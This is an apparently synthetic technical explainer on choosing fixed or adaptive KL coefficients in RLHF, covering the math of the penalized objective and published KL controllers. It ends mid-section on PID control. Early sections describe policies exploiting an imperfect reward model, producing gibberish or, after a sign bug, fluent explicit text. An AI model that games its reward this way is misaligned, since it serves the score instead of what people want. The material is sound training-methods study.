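# Fixed and adaptive KL coefficients in reinforcement learning from human feedback

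## What does the KL coefficient do, and why must someone choose it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. It suits goals that people recognize more easily than they can define, such as a helpful answer or a good summary. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary, but a person who reads two summaries can usually pick the better one.

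The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between responses and use them to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher when people would probably prefer the response. Finally, the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable.

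That last step can go wrong because the reward model is only an approximation, learned from comparisons among responses of a particular kind. With enough optimization, the model being trained will find responses that score well for reasons no labeler would endorse. The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference policy, and to penalize the model during training for moving away from it. The KL coefficient, written β, sets how strong this penalty is.

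### The objective, and a two-response example

"Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for whatever chooses actions. Here it means the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. With π for the policy and π_ref for the reference policy, training maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward model's score and the average runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected log-ratio of the two probabilities:

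KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x) ], with y drawn from π.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50 percent. If training raises A to 90 percent, the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. If the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0, this change raises the expected reward by 0.4. At β = 1, the KL penalty is 0.368, so the objective rises by only 0.032. A smaller change does better. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and renormalizes, which gives A about 73 percent at β = 1, 52.5 percent at β = 10, and more than 99.9 percent at β = 0.1.

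If a policy produces only a subset of the reference policy's responses and keeps their relative odds, its KL divergence from the reference is minus the natural logarithm of that subset's original probability. A divergence of ten nats, for example, corresponds to keeping only responses that together had about one chance in 22,000 under the reference policy.

A real language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so training code estimates the divergence from samples. In the procedure Lambert describes, the policy generates a response, and both the policy and the reference model compute the log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in it. The difference between the two models' summed log-probabilities is the estimate for that response. Because the samples come from the policy, the penalty is large where the policy assigns high probability to text that is improbable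 under the reference model.

### What the penalty is for

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes fine-tuning GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles. The paper gives three purposes for the KL penalty. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which rewards variety. It also keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, it was part of the task definition, because labelers judged only how positive or descriptive a continuation was, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

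The KL penalty includes an entropy bonus because the negative of the KL equals the policy's entropy plus the average log-probability that the reference policy assigns to the policy's responses. The first term rewards variety, and the second rewards text that is likely under the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues in effect tested the first term alone. They trained one model to score highly on a sentiment classifier with no KL penalty, and another with an entropy bonus in place of the penalty. Both reached a mean score that corresponds to 99.97 percent confidence that the text was positive, but both wrote gibberish, such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" So the pull toward the reference policy, rather than the reward for variety, kept the text readable, at least on this task.

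That pull keeps the language fluent but does not protect the content. In one training run from the same project, which ran while the researchers were asleep, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The paper reports that the model then produced the kind of content rated worst, in natural, fluent English. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon produced nothing else.

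*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used the same penalty for only two purposes, as an entropy bonus and to keep the policy near the outputs that the reward model saw in training. It omits coherence from the list, presumably because the labelers judged whole summaries and an incoherent one would lose the comparison anyway.

### Too small, too large

When β is too small, the policy exploits the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies at different values of β and asked labelers to compare their summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two became anti-correlated. Lambert lists some obvious symptoms, including repeated text, sudden switches of language, excessive special characters, and readable mathematical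 reasoning that ends in a wildly wrong answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes a subtler failure in which the policy collapses onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses, each of which might look acceptable when read alone.

When β is too large, the policy stays near the reference model. The labelers' comparisons are mostly wasted, and the developer has paid for a reinforcement-learning run that barely changed the model.

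The training objective cannot determine the right value of β. If the optimizer does its job, lowering β always raises the reward model's score, even where real quality is falling, so the score doesn't show when to stop. The right β depends on how far from the reference policy the reward model can still be trusted. Judging that takes evidence from outside the objective, such as human ratings, a better reward model, or someone reading samples, so β has to be chosen rather than derived.

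A developer can control the KL divergence in three ways. The first is to fix β before training and hold it constant. The second is to set a target divergence and let a controller raise β when the measured KL is above the target and lower it when the KL is below. The third is to set a hard limit on the KL, with no penalty for movement within that limit. Ziegler and colleagues used a constant β for summarization and a controller with targets of 6 and 10 nats for the two style tasks. They used the controller because runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare.

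### The algorithms that carry the coefficient

Most of the literature on β concerns one of three algorithms.

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization) raises or lowers the probability of each token according to how much better the outcome was than a second, learned network had predicted, and clips the incentive to change much in any one update.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) drops the second network and compares each response with the average of several responses to the same prompt.
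- **DPO** (direct preference optimization) skips both the reward model and the sampling, and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with a loss that comes from the exact solution of the penalized objective.

All three have a β, and in DPO it sits inside the loss, where no code needs to measure a KL at all.

### Why a bare value of β means little

It would be convenient if β = 0.05 meant the same thing everywhere. It doesn't, and the reasons compound.

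β is measured in reward per nat, so its effect depends on the scale of the reward. If the reward model in the two-response example scored A at 10 instead of 1, β = 1 would act as β = 0.1 did before. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's own samples, so their β is in standard deviations of reward per nat. Stiennon and colleagues only shifted their rewards so that human-written summaries scored 0 on average, which doesn't fix the scale because adding a constant to every reward leaves the trade-off unchanged. The two papers' coefficients are therefore in different units, even though the papers use the same formula.

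GRPO changes the unit of reward again. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the standard version, which subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying all raw rewards by ten therefore changes almost nothing. But the KL term is not divided, so on the scale of the raw reward the effective coefficient is β times the standard deviation, which differs from prompt to prompt. When all the responses to a prompt score nearly alike, the division magnifies small differences in reward, and the KL penalty is weak by comparison.

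The KL of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, but some code averages over tokens instead. If a response has 200 tokens and its log-ratio averages 0.05 nats per token, the sum is 10 nats and the average is 0.05. With β = 0.1, the summed penalty lowers the reward by 1.0, a full standard deviation on Ziegler's scale. The averaged penalty lowers it by 0.005, which is too small to affect training noticeably. The averaged version would need β = 20 to deduct as much as the sum.

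Even with an agreed convention, the effect of a KL target or coefficient depends on response length. The style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues had continuations of 24 tokens, so a target of 10 nats allowed about 0.4 nats of drift per token. Over a 1,000-token answer, the same target allows only 0.01 nats per token, a much tighter limit. Similarly, if drift per token is equal, a summed penalty with constant β penalizes long answers more than short ones.

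In PPO for language models, the code usually subtracts the penalty from the reward before it computes anything else. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes how each token receives a small negative reward based on the divergence at that token, while the reward model's score is added once, at the end of the response. Since each token gets credit or blame for everything that follows it, an early token that leads to high divergence later in the response is penalised for that divergence too. GRPO puts the penalty directly in the loss, next to the reward term. There the penalty on a token acts only through that token's own probabilities, so the token is not penalised for later divergence. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) makes the general point that a penalty in the reward differs from a penalty in the loss.

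In the GRPO formula, the division by response length applies to both the reward term and the penalty, so averaging does not by itself weaken the penalty relative to the reward. Multiplying β by 200 to convert between a sum and an average for a 200-token response would therefore overcorrect badly. Comparing two published coefficients requires the code, or at least the full objective. The KL divergence a run reached, given in summed nats with the response length, is usually a better basis for comparison than its β.

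### Two divergences under one name

It is also easy to confuse two KL divergences, which affects targets more than coefficients. PPO was built to prevent sudden changes in the policy, so it is concerned with the per-update KL, which compares the current policy with the one that generated the current batch of responses. The KL in the RLHF objective compares the current policy with the reference policy, which stays fixed for the whole run.

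The controller of Ziegler and colleagues adjusts β toward a target KL divergence from the reference. An earlier variant of PPO also doubled or halved β around a target KL, as Lambert recounts in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture that accompanies his book. But that variant penalized divergence from the previous iterate, so "adaptive β with a target KL" can describe two mechanisms that control different divergences. The same ambiguity appears in code. In the PPO example in Lambert's textbook, the logged quantity `approx_kl` is the per-update divergence, and according to a note, "reference" can mean the old policy there.

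The per-update KL and the KL from the reference can also differ in size. At the first gradient step on a fresh batch, the per-update KL is zero, however far the policy is from the reference. Many small updates can add up to a large drift, so limiting the size of each update does not replace β. Those limits may also have no effect. Lambert notes that many language-model runs take one gradient step per batch, in which case PPO's clipping never applies and the penalty toward the reference provides nearly all of the explicit regularization. Not all runs do this. Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, used four update passes per batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions, but only one for the 405-billion version, to keep training stable.

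## How are a fixed coefficient, a target divergence and a hard limit related?

If training always reached the exact optimum, a fixed coefficient, a target divergence and a hard limit would all lead to the same family of policies. Each β would correspond to exactly one attainable KL divergence, so choosing either would determine the other. Real training departs from this ideal in several ways, some of them large.

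### The optimum for a given β

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. In general form, the optimum from the two-response example is

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = E_ref[ exp(r/β) ]

Lambert calls this the reference tilted by the reward, hence "reward-tilted policy". To see why nothing beats it, write out the divergence of an arbitrary policy π from π_β:

KL(π ‖ π_β) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[r]/β + ln Z

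Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

The left side is the training objective. On the right, only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π_β and negative otherwise. The tilted policy π_β is therefore the unique optimum, and the maximum of the objective is β ln Z. In the two-response example at β = 1, the tilted policy scores 0.120 higher than the reference policy on this objective, and the 90 percent policy scores 0.032 higher than the reference policy.

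*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and notes that the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the tilted policy as the posterior.

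How far is the tilted policy from the reference? It helps to work with t = 1/β and treat ln Z as a function of t. Its first derivative is the mean reward under the tilted policy, and its second derivative is the variance of that reward. The divergence is t times the first derivative, minus ln Z. Differentiating with respect to t leaves t times the variance, and since dt/dβ = −1/β², the chain rule gives

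d KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) / dβ = −Var_β(r) / β³

where Var_β(r) is the variance of the reward under the tilted policy. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves the same thing with the letter β standing for 1/β. Several papers use that convention, and in them a larger β means a weaker penalty.

The variance of the reward is positive unless every response has the same reward, so the KL strictly decreases as β rises. It approaches zero as β becomes very large and rises toward a ceiling, which may be infinite, as β approaches zero. Each KL value in between corresponds to exactly one β.

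### A price and an amount

Now replace the penalty with a limit: maximize E[r] subject to KL ≤ ε. Pick the β whose tilted policy has a KL of exactly ε. Because that policy maximizes the penalized objective, every other policy π satisfies

E_π[r] ≤ E_{π_β}[r] − β · (ε − KL(π ‖ π_ref))

If π satisfies the limit, the bracket is zero or positive, so the reward of π is no higher than that of π_β. The penalized and limited problems therefore have the same solution.

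This makes β the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, which is the extra reward per nat that a slightly looser limit would allow. The derivative of the mean reward with respect to β is −Var_β(r)/β², and dividing it by the derivative of the KL with respect to β gives β. In the two-response example, a limit of 0.368 nats gives the 90 percent policy, and the multiplier is 1/ln 9, or about 0.455.

Theorists use the penalty and the limit interchangeably. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyzes RLHF with a KL limit to compare methods on equal terms, and shows that this is equivalent to the penalty that implementations usually have. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) starts from the limit and uses its Lagrangian to derive the tilted policy as the unique optimum for any fixed multiplier. An arbitrary β can still cause harm, because a β picked in advance corresponds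 to some KL limit that the developer may never have considered. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) makes a similar point about constraints on other quantities, such as safety scores, where a multiplier picked in advance generally solves a different constrained problem from the one the developer posed.

A fixed β sets the penalty per unit of KL divergence, and the reward then determines how far the policy diverges from the reference model. With a target divergence, β is instead adjusted during training to keep the divergence near the target.

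### What happens when the reward scale changes

If rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the optimal policy for a fixed KL coefficient β has the same reward variance and a mean reward that is higher by σ²/β. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is σ²/(2β²).

With σ = 1, a target divergence of 8 nats needs β = 0.25, and the mean reward rises by 4. If the reward model is then retrained and its scores are spread twice as widely, σ becomes 2. With β still at 0.25, the optimal divergence rises to 32 nats, and keeping it at 8 nats requires β = 0.5. A controller would make this adjustment automatically, while a developer using a fixed coefficient would have to notice the change and correct for it. Normalizing the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, removes this particular problem.

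Eliminating β from the two formulas gives a gain of σ√(2·KL), so each additional nat adds less reward than the one before. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that no algorithm can exceed a ceiling proportional to σ√KL when the reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) uses the version with the factor √2 to show that the gain minus the KL penalty is at most σ²/(2β). A normally distributed reward reaches that bound exactly. Heavier tails can allow larger gains, which matters when the heavy tail consists of reward-model errors.

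Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the gain under any reward distribution. The gain equals β times the sum of the KL divergences from the tilted policy to the reference and from the reference to the tilted policy. The formula shows that the square-root relationship isn't general, although they present it as disproving the relationship. For normal rewards, the relationship holds exactly, because the two divergences are equal and the gain is σ²/β.

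The normal distribution is a convenient assumption that shouldn't be relied on far from the mean. At 8 nats the average response scores four standard deviations above the reference policy's mean, a level that about 3 in 100,000 reference samples would reach. At 32 nats it scores eight standard deviations above, which fewer than one sample in 10^15 would reach. Nobody can draw enough samples from the reference policy to check whether the reward is still normally distributed that far out.

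### When the reward is only right or wrong

Many recent training runs replace the reward model with a checker, such as an answer key, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference policy succeeds 20 percent of the time. Tilting raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor, and as β approaches zero the success rate approaches 100 percent. In that limit, the policy is the reference policy restricted to its correct responses, and its KL from the reference is −ln 0.2 = ln 5, about 1.61 nats. The optimal policy's KL never exceeds this value because no higher reward is possible.

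The table compares this reward with a normally distributed one that has the same standard deviation under the reference policy, 0.4.

| β | KL of the optimum, normal reward | KL of the optimum, right-or-wrong reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 1.61 | 99.98% |
| 0.05 | 32 | 1.61 | above 99.99% |

The two columns nearly agree down to β = 0.25 but differ completely at smaller values. Matching the variance of two kinds of reward is therefore not enough to make a small coefficient transfer between them.

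A limit of 3 nats has no effect on the optimal reward in this example, so its multiplier is zero. With a target of 3 nats, however, a controller would keep lowering β toward zero, because the optimum stays below the target at every β. The policy can still reach 3 nats, but only through changes that don't increase the reward. For instance, a policy that always gives one correct answer, to which the reference policy assigned a probability of 0.001, has the same perfect score but is 6.9 nats from the reference.

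*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines this tie. With no penalty, every policy that is always correct scores 1, whether it keeps all the correct answers or only one. Any positive β breaks the tie in favor of the policy closest to the reference, which keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, while a slack limit leaves the policies tied. Dymetman also suggests replacing β with a quantity that is easier to interpret, the desired success rate of the optimum. Solving the tilt for β gives 1/β as the log-odds of the desired rate minus the log-odds of the reference rate. For example, raising the success rate from 20 to 90 percent takes β = 0.28.

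### Trained policies fall short of the optimum

Everything so far concerns the exact optimum. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) write the KL and the reward as functions of the coefficient, explicitly assuming that training converges to the tilted policy. Ziegler and colleagues checked how close training comes to that policy.

Ziegler and colleagues used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and a reward they knew exactly, a sentiment classifier's log-odds that a text is positive. To estimate the best achievable reward at each KL, they sampled many continuations from the reference policy and reweighted them by exp(r/β) for a range of β. They then plotted the PPO-trained policies against that curve. After training on 2 million continuations, the number in their main experiments, they found a significant gap between the policies and the curve, which more training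 largely closed.

Reweighting can trace the curve only at moderate divergences, because the sample must already contain the responses that the tilted policy favors, and at high KL those are very rare. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, study an estimator of this kind and note that with N samples it can never return more than ln N nats. An estimate of 8 nats therefore requires at least about 3,000 samples per prompt, and an estimate of 20 nats requires at least nearly 500 million.

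Monteiro Paes and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger models, using 1 billion parameters for summarization and 7 billion for safe responses to harmful prompts. They computed their curve from 10,000 reference samples per prompt, with a KL estimator algebraically the same as the one Phan and colleagues study, so the curve cannot extend past 9.2 nats. Within that range, PPO and GRPO stayed well below the curve at every KL tested, even though the researchers swept the settings and reported the best run. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the curve throughout.

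Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest a structural limitation of current reinforcement-learning methods. The older result suggests a more ordinary cause, too little training, though it comes from one small model generating 24 tokens at a time. Whichever explanation is right, β and KL don't correspond one-to-one in practice, because the divergence a run reaches also depends on its length and learning rate and varies between random seeds. A target does determine the divergence, but a policy at 8 nats can have much less reward than is achievable at that divergence.

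Korbak and colleagues say that their Bayesian account does not explain the finding by Bai et al. (2022) that reward grows roughly in proportion to √KL throughout RLHF training. If rewards were close to normally distributed, policies on the optimal curve would show this relationship. But trained policies seem to lie below that curve, so near-normal rewards can be at most part of the explanation.

### Policies the network cannot represent

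The derivation also assumes that π can be any distribution, but a language model can represent only the distributions its parameters allow. Korbak and colleagues point out that these may not include the tilted policy π_β. The best available policy is then the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_β), and the correspondence between the coefficient, the target and the limit can fail.

In a simple example, a model can represent only three policies: the reference, one 4 nats away from it that gains 1 unit of reward, and one 8 nats away that gains 3. With a limit of 5 nats, the policy at 4 nats is the best choice. No value of the coefficient β makes it optimal, because the reference has the highest objective when β is above 0.375 and the policy at 8 nats does when β is below that. A controller with a target of 4 nats would push β back and forth across 0.375 without settling on the policy at 4 nats.

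This problem would not arise if the model could represent mixtures. Flipping a coin between the reference and the 8-nat policy gives a gain of 1.5 at a KL of 4 nats or less, which is better than the policy in the middle. Neural networks can't in general represent the exact mixture of two of their own parameter settings, but they have many settings in between, so the gaps are presumably much smaller than in this example. Part of the correspondence holds even with gaps, because raising β never increases the KL at an exact optimum, even within a restricted set of policies.

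Dymetman describes a more worrying effect at small β. In an example with five possible answers, three of them correct, one candidate policy is correct 93 percent of the time and keeps nearly the original mix of correct answers. Another is correct 98 percent of the time but puts 88 percent of its probability on a single answer. The concentrated policy scores higher on the objective when β is below about 0.064. This trade-off arises only when the model can't represent the ideal policy. In that case, Dymetman argues, lowering β tends to favor policies that repeat a few correct answers, and the divergence can then exceed the ceiling that holds in the ideal case.

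### Noisy measurements

A controller or a limit acts on a KL estimated from sampled responses. For the tilted policy, the standard deviation of a single response's log-ratio is the reward's standard deviation divided by β. In the normal example with σ = 1 and β = 0.25, the log-ratio has a mean of 8 nats and a standard deviation of 4. The standard error is 1 nat for an average over 16 responses and 0.18 nats for an average over 512, the batch size Ziegler and colleagues used for summarization.

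Sampling errors in the KL estimate mostly cancel over many updates when the algorithm is tracking a target. They matter more for a hard limit, because a policy exactly at the limit will appear to exceed it in about half of all batches. Algorithms that learn the multiplier during training use the same noisy estimates. With a fixed β, the penalty is also computed from sampled log-ratios, but the noise cannot change β.

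### One coefficient for every prompt

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the training objective is an average of separate per-prompt objectives, so at the optimum the same coefficient β tilts each prompt's response distribution independently. The divergence therefore differs between prompts, and a target or limit on the batch average does not remove those differences.

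Suppose half the prompts have a reward variance of 0.25 and the other half 1.75, with normal rewards. At β = 0.25, the KL is 2 nats on the first half and 14 on the second, for an average of 8. Limiting every prompt to 8 nats would take two coefficients, 0.125 for the first half and about 0.33 for the second. In general, each prompt needs its own multiplier. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024) includes such state-dependent multipliers in its derivation.

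Besides variance, the divergence on a prompt depends on how likely the high-reward outputs are under the reference policy. In an example with eight possible outputs, Phan and colleagues fixed the reference policy and the range of rewards and changed only which outputs earned the high rewards. The divergence was small when those outputs were likely under the reference and much larger when they were rare. With right-or-wrong rewards, the ceiling on the divergence is about 0.1 nats for a prompt the reference policy answers correctly 90 percent of the time, and 4.6 nats for one it answers correctly 1 percent of the time.

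A shared β gets the most reward for a given average KL because it allows more divergence on the prompts where divergence raises the reward most. In the example with two groups of prompts, the average gain is 4, against about 3.65 with the per-prompt limit. But these figures assume the reward model's scores are accurate. The policy drifts 14 nats on the prompts where the scores vary most. If they vary because the reward model is unreliable there, the shared coefficient lets the policy drift furthest where the scores are least reliable.

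## How does a controller steer the divergence to a target?

A KL controller measures the divergence after each batch of responses and adjusts β before the next batch. Published controllers differ in which divergence they measure and how quickly they adjust β.

### Doubling and halving

The paper that introduced PPO includes a controller for the per-update KL. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, argued that it is hard to find one β that works across different problems, or even throughout one problem. After each update their rule compares the KL between the old and the new policy with a target:

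- If the KL is below the target divided by 1.5, halve β.
- If the KL is above 1.5 times the target, double β.
- Otherwise leave β alone.

With a target of 0.01 nats, one of the values tested on simulated robots, β does not change while the KL is between 0.0067 and 0.015. Engineers call such a range a dead band.

The per-update KL starts from zero at each update, and its size depends mostly on the current β. A bad β therefore does harm for only an update or two, and ten halvings reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. This is consistent with what Schulman and colleagues report, which is that the starting value of β is unimportant in practice, the results are not very sensitive to the constants 1.5 and 2, and updates with a KL far from the target are rare.

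The rule is still coarse. For small updates, the KL at the optimum of the penalized objective is proportional to 1/β², so doubling β divides the KL by four, while the dead band spans only a factor of 2.25. If every update reached its optimum, a KL that started at 1.6 times the target would alternate between 1.6 and 0.4 times the target indefinitely. Real updates stop after a few passes over the batch, so their KL presumably responds less sharply to changes in β.

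The same rule would shrink β far too much if it were applied to the KL from the reference, because that KL builds up over many updates. If the policy needed 30 updates to reach the target, the rule would halve β 30 times along the way, dividing it by about a billion.

### The gentler rule of Ziegler and colleagues

Ziegler and colleagues used a controller to make runs with different seeds comparable. In one experiment, they set a common target of 8 nats and ran five seeds per setting. They trained some policies directly on a sentiment classifier and others on reward models trained on a limited number of comparisons. Because the divergence was roughly equal across runs, differences in reward mostly reflect the quality of the reward model rather than how far each policy diverged.

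Their rule has two steps:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The first step computes the relative error, which is the fraction by which the measured KL misses the target, and limits it to 20 percent in either direction. The second step changes β by that fraction times 0.1, the controller's gain. With a target of 6 nats and a current β of 0.15, the rule gives the following results.

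| Measured KL | Relative error | After clipping | β multiplied by | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nats | +1.0 | +0.2 | 1.02 | 0.153 |
| 6.6 nats | +0.1 | +0.1 | 1.01 | 0.1515 |
| 3 nats | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.98 | 0.147 |

Because of the clipping, every KL above 7.2 nats raises β by the same 2 percent, whether it is 7.3 or 60. This protects β from a single extreme measurement, but it also prevents the controller from raising β faster when the KL is far above the target.

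At 2 percent per update, β takes 35 updates to double and about 116 to grow tenfold, which is slower than under the 2017 rule. The style tasks used 2 million responses in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 updates, so a doubling still takes less than 2 percent of a run.

Because the controller changes β by a percentage, its gain needs no retuning if all rewards grow tenfold and the right β grows with them. The controller needs about 116 more updates to reach the new value. β also stays positive, because each update multiplies it by a positive factor close to 1.

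### Gain, batch size and horizon

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) documents a reproduction of OpenAI's original code for these experiments. Hugging Face is a company that maintains widely used machine-learning libraries. In the code, the gain is a fraction:

new β = β · (1 + e · n_steps / horizon)

Both style tasks use an initial β of 0.15, a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000. If n_steps is the batch size, a batch of 1,024 gives a gain of 0.1024, which roughly matches the 0.1 in the paper.

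Keeping the horizon at 10,000 but training with batches of 64 gives a gain of 0.0064. β can then change by at most 0.13 percent per update, and at that rate it takes about 540 updates to double. That is about 35,000 responses, the same as with any other batch size. But the policy changes with each gradient update, and unless the learning rate is lowered for the smaller batch, 64 responses may move the policy about as far as 1,024 would. In that case, β adjusts about 16 times more slowly relative to the policy than it would with batches of 1,024.

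The same arithmetic limits how much a controller can change β in a short run. Over N responses, β can change by a factor of at most about exp(0.2 · N/horizon). For 20,000 responses and a horizon of 10,000, that factor is about 1.5, so the adaptive coefficient is close to a fixed one.

Other libraries have adopted the rule. The documentation for *AdaptiveKLController* in TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, describes the horizon only as a scaling factor for how aggressively β changes. It lists no default for the horizon, the target or the initial coefficient, so the user has to supply all three. OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* contains the same formula but describes n_steps as the "number of training steps taken". A developer who took this literally and passed 1 at each update, with a horizon of 10,000, would have a gain of 0.0001, and β would need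 nearly 35,000 updates to double. Passing the running total of steps would also be wrong, because the gain would grow throughout training.

The Hugging Face and PyTorch documentation also differ on which KL to measure. Hugging Face describes it as the divergence between the current policy and the previous one, while PyTorch describes it as the divergence between the newest policy and the initial one, which matches the formula of Ziegler and colleagues. Confusing the two could disable the penalty. Early in training with the original code, the logged per-update KL was about 0.0004 nats. If a controller with a target of 6 received this number, it would cut β by 2 percent at every update until the run ended.

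### Why the controller overshoots

For small errors, the rule of Ziegler and colleagues is nearly the same as

new ln β = ln β + gain · e

At any moment, ln β equals its starting value plus the gain times the sum of all past errors. This is integral control, in which the setting depends on the accumulated error. Proportional control depends on the current error, and derivative control on how fast the error is changing. Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a "log-space proportional controller", which is accurate for the change in ln β at each update. But the policy responds to β itself, which depends on the accumulated error.

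The standard update for a Lagrange multiplier moves the multiplier in proportion to the violation of a constraint. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) describe this update as integral control and say this is why it oscillates and overshoots.

Integral control has the advantage of leaving no steady error. β stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the run settles, it settles at the target, whatever the reward scale, learning rate or seed. Under a rule that set ln β from the current error alone, β could stay away from its starting value only if some error remained.

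If the required β keeps changing, though, the controller lags behind it. Suppose the β needed to hold 6 nats doubles over 500 updates because the policy keeps finding new ways to raise its score. Then ln β must rise by 0.0014 per update. With a gain of 0.1, an error of 1.4 percent produces that rise, so the KL stays at about 6.08 nats. With a gain of 0.0064, even the maximum clipped error raises ln β by only 0.0013 per update, so the KL moves steadily further above the target.

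Overshoot comes from the start of the run, when the policy is still a copy of the reference. The KL is zero, which is below the target, so the controller immediately lowers β, even if β was already right.

A toy model illustrates the size of the effect. Let the reward be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so that the optimal KL is 1/(2β²) and a target of 6 nats needs β = 0.289. Assume that each update closes 2 percent of the gap between the current KL and the optimal KL for the current β. With β fixed at 0.289, the KL would rise smoothly to 6 nats without exceeding it. If β instead starts at 0.289 and is adaptive, the controller lowers it by 2 percent per update while the KL is still low. The KL reaches 6 nats after about 32 updates, but by then β is only 54 percent of its correct value. The KL keeps rising to about 9 nats, around update 55, before β recovers enough to bring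 it down. It then oscillates around the target for a few hundred updates.

In the same model, a gain of 0.0064 lowers the peak to about 6.8 nats, but the KL takes about 160 updates to reach it. The low gain therefore overshoots less but fails to follow a moving β, and no single gain is best at both.

Real overshoot also depends on things this simple model leaves out. Hugging Face saw the KL reach 17.5 nats, against a target of 6, in one seed of a run with GPT-2 XL, a larger GPT-2. They traced the spike to PyTorch's version of Adam, a standard optimizer, which places a small stabilizing constant differently from the TensorFlow version in OpenAI's code and so makes the first updates larger. In their comparison, the per-update KL early in training was six times larger with PyTorch's version. The smaller GPT-2 performed about the same with either. A controller that can raise β by only 2 percent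 per update is unlikely to stop such a spike, and the remedy was to change the optimizer.

### Extra terms, smoothing and bounds

Engineers usually reduce overshoot with a PID controller, which adds proportional and derivative terms to the integral one. Applied to β, the proportional term would raise the coefficient as soon as the KL exceeded the target and remove the increase once the error was gone. The derivative term would raise β while the KL was climbing fast, even if it was still below the target. Stooke and colleagues added both terms to the multiplier update and tested the result on Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot must limit a measure of unsafe behavior. They report the best results on that benchmark at the time and less sensitivity to hyperparameters.

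In an appendix, the later *Saute RL* (2022) compares a PID multiplier with an ordinary one on its own safety tasks and finds no significant difference, even after considerable tuning. On one driving task, both had an average task score of 2.91. The PID version had a lower average safety cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but a higher 99th-percentile cost, 83 against 64. Both papers study simulated control problems with a limit on safety cost, so they are at best indirect evidence about a KL penalty on a language model.

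PID control of β itself appears in Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, which trains a vision-language model to use image tools such as cropping and text recognition. The rewards do not come from human preferences, but the penalty works in the same way. The formula is

new β = β · (1 + 0.30 · e + 0.05 · I + 0.10 · Δe)

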